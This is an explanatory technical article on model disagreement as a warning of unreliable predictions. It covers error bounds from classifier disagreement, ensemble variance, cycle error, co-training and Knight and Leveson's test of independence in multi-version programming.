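# Disagreement between learned models as a warning of unreliable predictions

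## What it means for two models to disagree, and what that is meant to reveal

Model disagreement is a way to spot unreliable predictions. A learned model is a program fit to examples. It returns an answer for almost any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and its bad answers usually look much like its good ones. To help catch them, a user can run a second learned model whose output ought to match the first's, and treat a mismatch as a warning. Versions of this technique appear in robotics, image classification, translation and work on large language models.

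A generated video can follow a robot's motion fairly closely and still get the physical result wrong. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) filmed robots and human hands handling objects. They then gave the opening image and the recorded actions to world models, which are large networks, here video generators, that simulate what a sequence of actions would do. In one clip the gripper misses the fruit it reaches for, but the generated video shows a convincing, successful grasp. On full recordings of one robot, about two minutes each, five models scored between 33 and 60 out of 100 for getting physical outcomes right. The best of them scored higher, 73, for following the motion of the arm and the objects.

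The likely cause is the training data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Happy Path* that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a grasp that lands a centimetre off or closes too early rarely appears in them. In their simulated tests of five pretrained models, the best one predicted object motion with an error only 10.4% below that of a baseline that repeats the first frame, and two did worse than the baseline. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a case in which a real attempt to lift a milk carton fails but the model generates a clean lift. It attributes this to a learned success prior, meaning that the model generates the outcome most common in its training data.

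A model's own confidence is not always available or useful for identifying unreliable predictions. Most video models don't report their confidence, according to Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*. Some robot models output a value, a number that should be high when the actions will accomplish the task. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 484 action sequences that had failed in simulation and checked the value that a released model gave each one. The value was above 0.5 for 79% of them. On average, successful sequences scored 0.002 higher than failing ones, a negligible difference.

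Classifiers have a related weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has only learned to tell cats from dogs. Its confidence reflects which of the two labels fits better, so it can confidently label a picture of an airplane "cat" if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. Developers can train a better confidence signal, but they have to add it to the model themselves. Mei and colleagues added a small network that estimates whether each region of the generated video is accurate, and the regions it was uncertain about corresponded to the hallucinated ones.

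### The basic terms

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. New X-rays from the original hospital are in-distribution, and those from other hospitals are out-of-distribution (OOD). After some shifts, the model still has a correct label for the input (a cartoon cat is still a cat). Other shifts introduce things for which it has no correct label, like the airplane above.

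In theory, there are two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the task itself, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili has a 50% chance of guessing either one correctly. Looking up the word would remove the epistemic uncertainty about its meaning, but nothing would reduce the aleatoric uncertainty about the coin.

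Disagreement is one way to measure the epistemic part. Suppose several models, each written θ, all fit the training data. A standard decomposition of the total uncertainty about an answer y, given an input x, is

H(y | x) = E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each model, and the second is how much the models disagree. If two models both give a coin a 50% chance of heads, the uncertainty within each model is one bit and the disagreement is zero. For "kichwa", one model might give "head" a probability of 100% while the other gives "tail" 100%. The uncertainty within each model is then zero, and the disagreement is one bit.

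This account simplifies the field. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, note that a rival school measures epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, and would call it nearly minimal in the "kichwa" case because only two are left. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two terms rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. More data may also fail to remove epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some non-random uncertainty survives any amount of data from the usual source, although a single observation of another kind eliminates it. A robot maker with records of a million successful grasps may have roughly this problem with missed grasps, which more records of successes might not resolve.

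Two very common measures of quality are calibration and AUROC. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the robot values above, Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.497. It rose to 0.743 after they retrained the model with verified failures, which means the model rated the failing sequence worse than the successful one in about three of every four random pairs.

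A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Counting alarms alone is also misleading. On another set of tasks, the released model of Xu and colleagues gave a value above 0.5 to only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it did so for only 0.3% of successful ones, so it gave low values to nearly all sequences whether they failed or succeeded.

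### Unfamiliar, wrong and harmful

A warning can be about an unfamiliar input, a wrong prediction or a harmful outcome, and discussions of detection often switch between these meanings.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened ordinary photographs step by step. At the strongest setting, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 38%, yet it still correctly labelled one washed-out cat, despite the unfamiliar input. An unaltered photograph of a frog from the same test set got the label "ship", even though that kind of input was familiar. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be judged by the errors it catches, and that novelty is at best a proxy for error. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) had already treated detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs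 as separate problems.

Whether a prediction error does damage depends on how someone uses the prediction. In one of the driving examples in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024), a robot car's software wrongly predicts that parked cars will turn, but the car still drives as it should. In another, the software wrongly predicts that a stopped truck will move off, and the car changes lanes and collides. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) measures this effect in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. It compares two models whose total prediction errors were within 1% of each other. Planning succeeded 97% of the time with one model and 37% with the other, because the first model's errors fell on irrelevant details such as a distractor object, while the second got the agent, key and door wrong.

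A model can also cause harm when its inputs are familiar and it seems to work. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) imagine a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly ranks patients with fast-growing tumours as likely to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though such tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients now die even earlier, and the model's ranking looks as good as before or better. Its predicted probabilities would no longer match the outcomes, however, so checking calibration might reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the ranking. Plaut mentions a simpler case, in which developers saw a fault before release and deemed it acceptable.

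Disagreement between models is most directly evidence of error, because when two models give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. Models that agree may still share the same mistake. Novel inputs are a common reason for models to disagree. A disagreement score does not measure harm, because its calculation does not include the consequences of a wrong prediction.

### Four kinds of pair

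In the table below, s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. A hat marks a prediction, and a tilde marks something mapped back. A forward model predicts s′ from s and a. An inverse model infers a from s and s′, and a backward model predicts s from s′ and a.

| Pair | What goes in | What is compared | What number comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of the same task | The same input for every model | Their outputs | Spread of the outputs; for labels, same or different |
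| Forward and inverse model | s and a into the forward model, then s and ŝ′ into the inverse model | The action a and the inferred action â | Distance between two actions |
| Forward and backward model | s and a into the forward model, then ŝ′ and a into the backward model | The state s and the recovered state s̃ | Distance between two states |
| A mapping and its return mapping | x into the first mapping, its output into the second | x and what returns, x̃ | Cycle error: the distance between them |

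In the missed-fruit example, an ensemble would consist of several models of the same task, each given the opening image and the command. If three generated a full gripper and two an empty one, their disagreement would indicate uncertainty. However, Mei and colleagues consider running several copies generally intractable for video models with billions of parameters.

An inverse model would infer the arm's movement from the opening image and the imagined one, which shows the fruit in the gripper. To hold the fruit, the gripper must have closed around it. The actual command closed the gripper a little to one side, and this mismatch is a warning that the imagined image may be wrong. Some robots already have both kinds of model for another purpose. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes one design in which a video model generates a future and an inverse model turns it into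 motor commands.

The order of the steps can also change. *World Action Verifier* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a plausible future state, infers an action that would reach it, runs the forward model on that action, and measures the distance between the resulting state and the one it started with. The forward model runs last because it is often the least reliable component when action data are scarce. If it ran first, strange images from it would cause errors in the inverse model too.

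A backward model would take the command and the imagined outcome, a full gripper, and reconstruct the scene before the grasp. A reconstruction consistent with both would put the fruit where the gripper closed, a few centimetres from where it really lay.

Return mappings don't require states and actions. For example, one program can translate an English sentence into French and a second can translate the French back into English. If "she did not sign" comes back as "she signed", one of the programs dropped the negation, but the cycle error alone doesn't show which one.

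### Before acting and after

A robot cannot observe the next state until it has moved, so every comparison in the table uses predicted outcomes. The score is therefore available while the robot can still refrain from moving. How to respond to the score is a separate choice. Plaut wants agents to ask for help when they are uncertain. Liu and colleagues instead execute the action with the largest mismatch, because they expect it to produce the most informative training data.

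An early signal is useful only if it responds to the change that has occurred. Plaut reports experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall, as competently as before. An ensemble method for deciding when to ask for help did no better than asking at random.

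After the robot acts, a more direct check is possible using the prediction residual, which is the distance between the predicted next state and the observed one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) trained five forward models on a simulated robot's normal behaviour. At each step they drew 200 possible next states from each model, measured the squared difference between each of the 1,000 predictions and the observed state, and combined the results into one score. They used a threshold set from normal data to decide which scores counted as anomalies.

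In one run, an outside force began pushing the robot arm after 50 steps, and the errors of most of the predictions jumped together. That suggests the five models still largely agreed and were wrong as a group. If so, their spread would have been a poor warning, and only the residual gave a useful one. The residual is stronger evidence than the spread because it compares a model's prediction with what actually happened, but it is available only after the action has been taken. That delay matters little when the mistake is a missed fruit, but a great deal when it is a bad lane change.

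### One prediction or a whole data set

Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient cares about the reliability of her own test result, whereas machine-learning papers often report an average. A hospital deciding whether to buy the classifier wants the average. Disagreement between models can inform either the patient or the hospital, but the calculations and the standard of success differ.

The hospital's basic measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. If two classifiers differ on 120 of 1,000 scans, the rate is 12%, and the hospital can calculate it without labeling any scans. To estimate accuracy from this rate, it must also make an assumption about how often both models are wrong on the same scan. The method works if the estimated accuracy is close to the real accuracy.

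A patient whose scan is misread needs it to score higher than the scans the classifier gets right, and AUROC measures how often that happens. Good performance at ranking scans guarantees little about performance at estimating overall accuracy, and vice versa. An accuracy estimate of 88% can be exactly right without identifying any of the misread scans, and a score can rank the scans well but give a very inaccurate estimate of how many are misread.

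The same split affects what "out-of-distribution" (OOD) means. Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD when a model's accuracy on it drops below a level the user fixes in advance. They regard this definition as unambiguous and usable for noticing a decline over time, but it applies to the set as a whole and doesn't determine whether any single image is OOD.

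## What disagreement can and cannot prove about error

Suppose the hospital's two classifiers, which differ on 120 of 1,000 scans, choose between "tumour" and "no tumour". Exactly one classifier is wrong on each of those 120 scans, so together they have made at least 120 mistakes. One classifier could have made all 120, or each could have made 60. On each of the 880 scans where they agree, both could be right or both could be wrong.

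### Two classifiers

Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of classifier 1 and classifier 2. An input that only one of them gets wrong adds to one error rate and always produces a disagreement. An input that both get wrong adds to both error rates, but it produces a disagreement only if their wrong answers differ. The sum e₁ + e₂ therefore counts such an input once too often if the wrong answers differ, and twice too often if they are the same. Correcting for this gives

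disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − P(both wrong) − P(both wrong with the same answer)

If there are only two labels, two wrong answers are always the same, and the formula becomes

disagreement rate = e₁ + e₂ − 2P(both wrong)

In the textbook *Machine Learning: The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2026) calls P(both wrong) the tandem loss and proves the two-class formula for the average over all pairs in a group of classifiers.

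The terms after the minus signs cannot be negative, so the disagreement rate never exceeds e₁ + e₂. Disagreement therefore proves a minimum level of error. If the hospital's classifiers disagree on 12% of scans, their error rates add up to at least 12% and average at least 6%, regardless of the scans or how the classifiers learned. The disagreement rate does not set a similar maximum, because both classifiers could be wrong on any number of the remaining scans.

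The hospital can put an upper limit on classifier 2's error rate, e₂, if it already knows classifier 1's error rate, e₁, on these scans. Classifier 2 can be wrong only where classifier 1 is also wrong or where the two disagree, so e₂ is at most e₁ plus the disagreement rate. If e₁ is 5% and the classifiers disagree on 12% of scans, e₂ must lie between 7% and 17%. These limits are valid only if the 5% holds for the new scans, and an error rate measured before a distribution shift may not.

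### How shared errors hide

The next table shows three cases with two possible labels. When classifier 1 gets an input wrong and classifier 2 gets it right, their disagreement flags the error.

| Case | Error rate of each classifier | Both wrong | Disagreement rate | Share of classifier 1's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 1% | 18% | 90% |
| Mostly shared errors | 10% | 8% | 4% | 20% |
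| Mostly shared errors, after a shift | 30% | 28% | 4% | 7% |

Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. Both are then wrong on 10% of 10% of the inputs, or 1%. Each is wrong alone on another 9%, so they disagree on 18% of inputs, and only a tenth of classifier 1's errors go undetected.

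If the classifiers make the same error on 8% of inputs, each is wrong alone on another 2%. Each still has a 10% error rate, but they now disagree on 4% of inputs instead of 18%, and four out of five of each classifier's errors produce no disagreement. Anyone who took low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would prefer this pair to the independent one.

Now suppose the hospital installs a new scanner, each classifier's error rate rises to 30%, and both are wrong on the same 28% of scans. Each is still wrong alone on 2%, so the disagreement rate is still 4%, and a monitor that tracks disagreement would not detect that error has tripled.

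Even with more unlabelled scans, no calculation on the two classifiers' outputs alone can tell the last two rows apart, because the outputs could be identical in both, with only the true diagnoses differing. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) derive a bound that relies on a second model trained to disagree with the first, but they say that bounding error under distribution shift is impossible without assumptions.

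Disagreement also produces false alarms. In all three rows, classifier 1 is right on half of the inputs where the two classifiers disagree, because their error rates are equal. A less accurate classifier 2 increases the share of false alarms. If its error rate is 20% and the errors are independent, the classifiers still disagree on 80% of classifier 1's errors, but the overall disagreement rate rises to 26%, and only about three in ten disagreements are errors by classifier 1.

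With more than two labels, shared errors are less dangerous when the wrong answers differ. In the middle row, both classifiers are wrong on 8% of inputs. If there are many labels and the two never choose the same wrong one, they disagree on 12% of inputs, including all of classifier 1's errors. Comparing the classifiers misses an error only when both give the same wrong answer, which is why the identity needs its last term.

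Adding more classifiers and taking a majority vote does not change what disagreement proves, but it can change how often the final answer is wrong. Seldin describes a best case in which each classifier is wrong on a different part of the data. With five classifiers, each wrong on its own fifth, any two disagree on 40% of inputs, yet the majority is always right. Heavy disagreement is therefore compatible with a perfect combined answer. A vote can also be wrong more often than its members. Suppose two of three classifiers are wrong on each of 60% of inputs, with the mistakes spread evenly among the three. Each classifier then has an error rate of 40%, but the majority is wrong 60% of the time. Seldin proves that the majority's error rate can be at most twice the members' average.

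### Numbers instead of labels

For predictions that are numbers, such as the position of an object, the distance between two predictions matters as well as whether they differ. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between this distance and squared error. Let f be the true value, Vᵢ the prediction of model i, and V̄ the average of all the predictions. Then

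(V̄ − f)² = average of (Vᵢ − f)² − average of (Vᵢ − V̄)²

The squared error of the average prediction equals the models' average squared error minus their spread, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. The relation holds because each model's error is the sum of its difference from the average prediction and the average prediction's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but it averages to zero because the models' differences from their own average add up to zero. The relation also holds for weighted averages if the weights add up to one.

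For example, suppose three models predict that a piece of fruit will end up 11, 13 and 15 cm from the edge of a table, and it ends up at 10 cm. The squared errors are 1, 9 and 25, with an average of about 11.7. The spread around the average prediction of 13 cm is about 2.7. The difference is 9, which is the squared error of the average prediction, since it is 3 cm off. If the fruit instead rolls to 30 cm, the average squared error rises to about 292, but the spread is still 2.7 because it is calculated from the predictions alone.

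Because a squared error cannot be negative, the relation also implies that the models' average squared error is at least as large as their spread. This is the numerical counterpart of the rule for classifiers. If two models predict positions 4 cm apart, their spread is 4 square centimetres, so their average squared error is at least that large and at least one of them must be off by 2 cm or more. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a large spread always comes with a large average error, but a small spread does not necessarily imply a small error.

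For a fixed value of the models' average error, a larger spread makes their average prediction better, because their mistakes offset each other more. Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree for this reason and suggested training each one on a different part of the data. The spread is a useful warning only if the average prediction also tends to be bad on inputs where the models are far apart, which the formula does not guarantee.

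They trained five small networks on 200 points from a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, and found that the correlation between spread and error was "quite strong, although not perfect". They offer a partial explanation. Networks that all fit the same training examples must agree closely near those examples, so a large spread cannot appear right next to one. Far from the examples, the networks are free to agree or disagree. If they are all biased in the same way, they will implement similar functions and agree even outside the training set. The spread then nearly vanishes, and the average prediction is about as bad as the individual ones.

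*Combining Predictors* describes a version of this split that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared error. The divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so it suits models that output probabilities.

### Going there and back

For a mapping and its return mapping, the measure of disagreement is the cycle error, the distance between the original input x and what returns, x̃. Let y be the correct output for x. The forward mapping returns y + δ, where δ is its error. The return mapping, if it received the correct y, would produce x + η, where η is its own error. Since it actually receives y + δ, the result is, to first order,

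x̃ − x ≈ (slope of the return mapping at y) × δ + η

The slope is the amount by which the return mapping's output changes when its input changes slightly. The cycle error is therefore the forward mapping's error, carried through the return mapping, plus the return mapping's own error. (For images or sentences there are many numbers instead of one, and a matrix of slopes replaces the single slope.)

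These two parts can cancel. Suppose the truth is y = 2x, the forward model computes 2.2x and the return model computes y/2.2. For x = 10 the correct output is 20, but the forward model gives 22, which is 10% too high. The return model turns 22 back into 10, so the cycle error is zero. In the formula, the return model shrinks the forward error of 2 to about 0.91, and its own error is about −0.91.

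The same thing happens with any forward model, however bad, if the return model is its exact inverse. Two translation programs that both swap the words for "left" and "right" would return every sentence intact, although each translation would send the reader the wrong way. This cancellation is a particular risk when developers train the two models together to keep the cycle error small, because the models can do that by being consistent with each other without being correct.

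Even without cancellation, an error in the forward model can leave the cycle error almost unchanged if the return mapping's output hardly depends on the part of the prediction that is wrong. For example, if the return mapping reconstructs a robot's starting position from the arm alone, the forward model could put the fruit anywhere in its predicted image without affecting the cycle error.

The opposite failure, a large cycle error with a correct forward answer, occurs when the task is many-to-one, meaning that several inputs have the same correct output. The square of −3 is 9, but a return mapping that takes the positive root gives 3, so the cycle error is 6 although the forward answer was right. Such cases are common in language. A French sentence that addresses a friend as "tu" becomes "you" in English, and a return translation may well choose the formal "vous". The English is correct but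 doesn't contain the information needed to recover the original word.

So a mismatch proves less here than it does for two classifiers. A cycle error proves that one of the mappings is wrong only if the output determines the input. Even then, attributing the error to the forward mapping requires some knowledge of the return mapping. For instance, if the return mapping's error is known to be at most 0.1, at least 0.9 of a cycle error of 1 must come from the forward mapping.

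### What independence would buy

All these gaps come from errors that models share or that cancel. With reason to believe that errors were independent, a user could learn much more from disagreement. Take two classifiers with two labels and the same unknown error rate e. If their errors are independent, they disagree at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so a user who observes 18% disagreement can calculate, without labelling anything, that e is either 10% or 90%. The 90% solution describes classifiers that have learned the task well but with the labels swapped. To rule it out, the user needs outside knowledge, such as a few labelled examples.

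Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Co-training uses mostly unlabelled data to train two classifiers that see different parts of each example. In one of the paper's examples, the classifiers decide whether a phrase names a person, an organisation or a location. One sees only the phrase, and the other sees only the surrounding words. The paper assumes that the two parts are independent given the label, so once someone knows that a phrase names a person, the particular name gives no further clue about the words around it.

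Under this assumption, the label is the only thing the two parts have in common. If a classifier that uses only the name and a classifier that uses only the context agree most of the time, their agreement must come from the label, so both must have learned something about it. Finding such a pair requires no labelled data.

The resulting bound is simple if the sample is large enough for statistical noise to be ignored. Consider the examples to which classifier 2 gives a certain label, and let q be the share of them to which classifier 1 gives a different one. If q is below one half for every label, then classifier 1's error rate on examples that truly have that label is at most

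q / (1 − 2q)

A q of 4% guarantees an error rate of at most about 4.3%. At 20% the bound rises to 33%, and at 50% there is no guarantee. The theorem adds a correction for chance when samples are smaller. It also limits the error of classifiers that sometimes decline to answer, but only on the examples they do answer. As in the simpler calculation, the bound holds only up to a relabelling of the classes, so a classifier that systematically called people "locations" could still get a low bound. Finding out which label is which takes a smaller amount of labelled data.

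By contrast, after the hospital installed the new scanner, the classifiers' disagreement rate was 4%. If the disagreements were spread evenly over both labels, the formula would give an upper bound of 4.3% on the error rate, but the actual rate was 30%. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption failed because the classifiers were wrong on the same scans, which can't be detected from the disagreement rate.

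Dasgupta and colleagues call the assumption strong and concede that it is "at best only approximately true in practice". It is even harder to defend when both models receive the same input. A blurred scan of a healthy lung is difficult for both classifiers, even if they were trained separately, so even given the correct label, an error by one makes an error by the other more likely.

### Knight and Leveson's test of independence

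Software engineers had faced the same question about programs written by people. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run on the same input, and a voter compares the results. In an Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount for too long. On part of the Swedish railways, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing safety software by running two versions on many cases and accepting every output on which they agreed. The calculations behind these designs assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

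Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write a program that decides from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate reference program. They counted a failure if any of 241 outputs differed or if the program crashed.

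Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. That is 100 standard deviations above the expected value, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

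Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so habits shared among students at one university do not explain the shared failures. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Anyone checking the Virginia program against the Irvine one would have had no correct answer to compare with whenever the Virginia program was wrong.

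About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Several students, for example, tried to check whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, but considered only one of the two angles for which this is true. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who work separately go wrong in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were "surprisingly similar". They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, two well-tested models might disagree less often and still share the important errors.

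However, programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. In terms of the identity above, Knight and Leveson measured how often programs were wrong on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. Comparing all 241 outputs could therefore still have exposed some of these shared failures. But if two programs both get the launch decision wrong, comparing their decisions cannot expose the error, because the decision has only two possible values and they must give the same one.

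The experiment covered one problem, the programs were fairly short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded that running several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) again rejected independence, for 48 programs written by AI agents from the same specification, although majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a wider set of 224 programming problems and found that voting achieved less than half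 of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

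## Ensembles: several models trained on the same task

The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment could each choose their own approach. The members of an ensemble usually have less room to differ, because they learn from the same examples and share an architecture (the size and arrangement of a network's layers). Their disagreement is informative only if the remaining differences lead to different answers on inputs the training data did not prepare them for.

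### What differs between members

A neural network starts with random weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and sees its training examples in a random order, so training again with other random numbers produces a somewhat different network. Researchers call a group of such networks a deep ensemble. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each member also gets its own sample of the data. The developer draws N times at random from the N examples, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some examples appear several times in a sample and about 37% don't appear at all. Developers can also give the members different architectures or training settings.

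*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on a variety of deep-learning tasks, randomness in training caused more of the variation between models than the sample of training data did. Training the members separately may also matter. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a game-playing method with three separately initialised members, each trained on different batches of data, did much better than one that obtained its three members by a sampling scheme. The paper suggests that the separately trained members were more independent of each other.

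Krogh and Vedelsby's point is that members must agree near the data but can spread apart away from it. For example, suppose three models each fit a straight line to measurements of how far a piece of fruit rolls when a robot pushes it. All the pushes had a strength of about 5, and the fruit rolled about 10 cm. The three lines must pass close to that point, but noise in the bootstrap samples gives them slopes of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. They all predict 10 cm for a push of 5, but 48, 50 and 52 cm for a push of 25. This spread is a sign that the data no longer determine the answer.

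If a raised edge stops the fruit at 20 cm, all three predictions are wrong by about 30 cm, yet they still lie within 4 cm of each other. The models can differ in slope, but none can represent a curve that levels off. Neural networks are far more flexible than straight lines, but ordinary training does not force their predictions to differ either.

### Turning predictions into a score

The usual measure of disagreement for numerical predictions is the variance of the members' outputs. For labels, a user can count the members' votes. If the members output probabilities, the user can calculate the mutual information between the prediction and the member, which is the disagreement term I(y; θ | x) in the entropy formula given earlier.

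If two classifiers give a scan a 90% and a 30% probability of showing a tumour, their average is 60%, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The separate predictions have entropies of 0.47 and 0.88 bits, which average 0.68. This average is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.30 bits (calculated from unrounded values) are epistemic. If both classifiers had given 60%, the total would still be 0.97 bits, but all of it would be aleatoric.

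Counting votes discards some of this information. If one binary classifier gives a label a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they vote for different labels, although the mutual information is only 0.0003 bits. With probabilities of 99% and 60%, they vote for the same label, but the mutual information is 0.21 bits.

There is a similar split for numbers if each member i predicts both a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the second being its estimate of the noise in the outcome. With μ̄ for the average of the means,

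total variance = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. If three members predict that the fruit will stop at 11, 13 and 15 cm, and each gives a standard deviation of 2 cm, the aleatoric part is 4 square centimetres and the epistemic part is about 2.7.

Drawing possible outcomes from all the members and calculating their variance gives only the total uncertainty, which combines disagreement between members with ordinary noise. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, argue that this is a problem for a robot that must avoid unfamiliar situations. The robot may refuse safe actions because their outcomes are a little random, or accept dangerous ones because the noise hides the disagreement. Seo and colleagues instead use a version of the entropy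 split with a different measure of entropy that is easier to calculate for this kind of prediction.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), treats ensemble disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and warns against reading it as a comprehensive anomaly score.

### Ensembles of forward models

Ensembles became a common tool in robotics because a robot that plans with a forward model can exploit the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts a large reward for an action, a planner that searches for large rewards will tend to find that action.

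*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which simulates each candidate sequence of actions many times, using different members of a bootstrapped ensemble, and picks the sequence with the best average result. A sequence that succeeds only under one member's predictions therefore gets a poor average. OATML (2019), a machine-learning group at Oxford, combined the mean and standard deviation of five agents' value estimates to decide when a human should intervene.

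Two methods from 2020 applied ensembles to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. *MOReL* ends a simulated episode with a large penalty if the largest distance between any two members' predictions exceeds a threshold. *MOPO* instead subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward, based on the largest uncertainty that any member estimates for its own prediction. This uncertainty can be high even when all the members make the same prediction, so it is not strictly a measure of disagreement.

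Haider and colleagues used an ensemble differently in the simulated robot experiments described earlier. Each of the five bootstrapped members of their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) predicts a mean and a variance for every feature of the next state. The detector measures 1,000 errors at each step and keeps only the smallest, on the reasoning that one correct prediction is enough to show that the ensemble anticipated the outcome. This rule worked better than taking the mean, median or largest error.

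If we ignore the noise around each one, the three fruit predictions of 11, 13 and 15 cm show how this differs from disagreement. If the fruit stops at 15 cm, one member was right, so the smallest squared error is zero and there is no alarm. If it rolls to 30 cm, the smallest squared error is 225. The spread is about 2.7 in both cases. PEDM can therefore detect an error that all the members share, but only after the robot has moved. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) also compares predicted states with observed ones.

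In theory, the detector would miss real changes if it used enough samples, because one of them would land close to almost any outcome. Haider and colleagues did not see this happen with 200 samples per member.

### How closely the spread follows error

Haider and colleagues also tested the variance of the 1,000 predictions as a score on its own. They used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, running with a two-legged "half-cheetah", pushing an object and reaching for a target. At a random moment in each episode, they changed the robot's mass, altered its actions or applied an outside force. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing steps after the change from steps before it.

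| Score | Pole | Half-cheetah | Pushing | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Likelihood of the observed state | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Smallest error against the observed state | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

On two of the four tasks, the variance detected the changes no better than guessing. The same five models detected them well once the score included the observed state, so the problem was the variance rather than the models. Haider and colleagues conjecture that the members often make similar, wrong and overconfident predictions in abnormal states. But the variance also includes each member's estimate of noise, so the results don't isolate the disagreement between the members' means. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ensemble disagreement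 scored 0.518 at detecting delayed observations, compared with 0.688 for a forward model's error.

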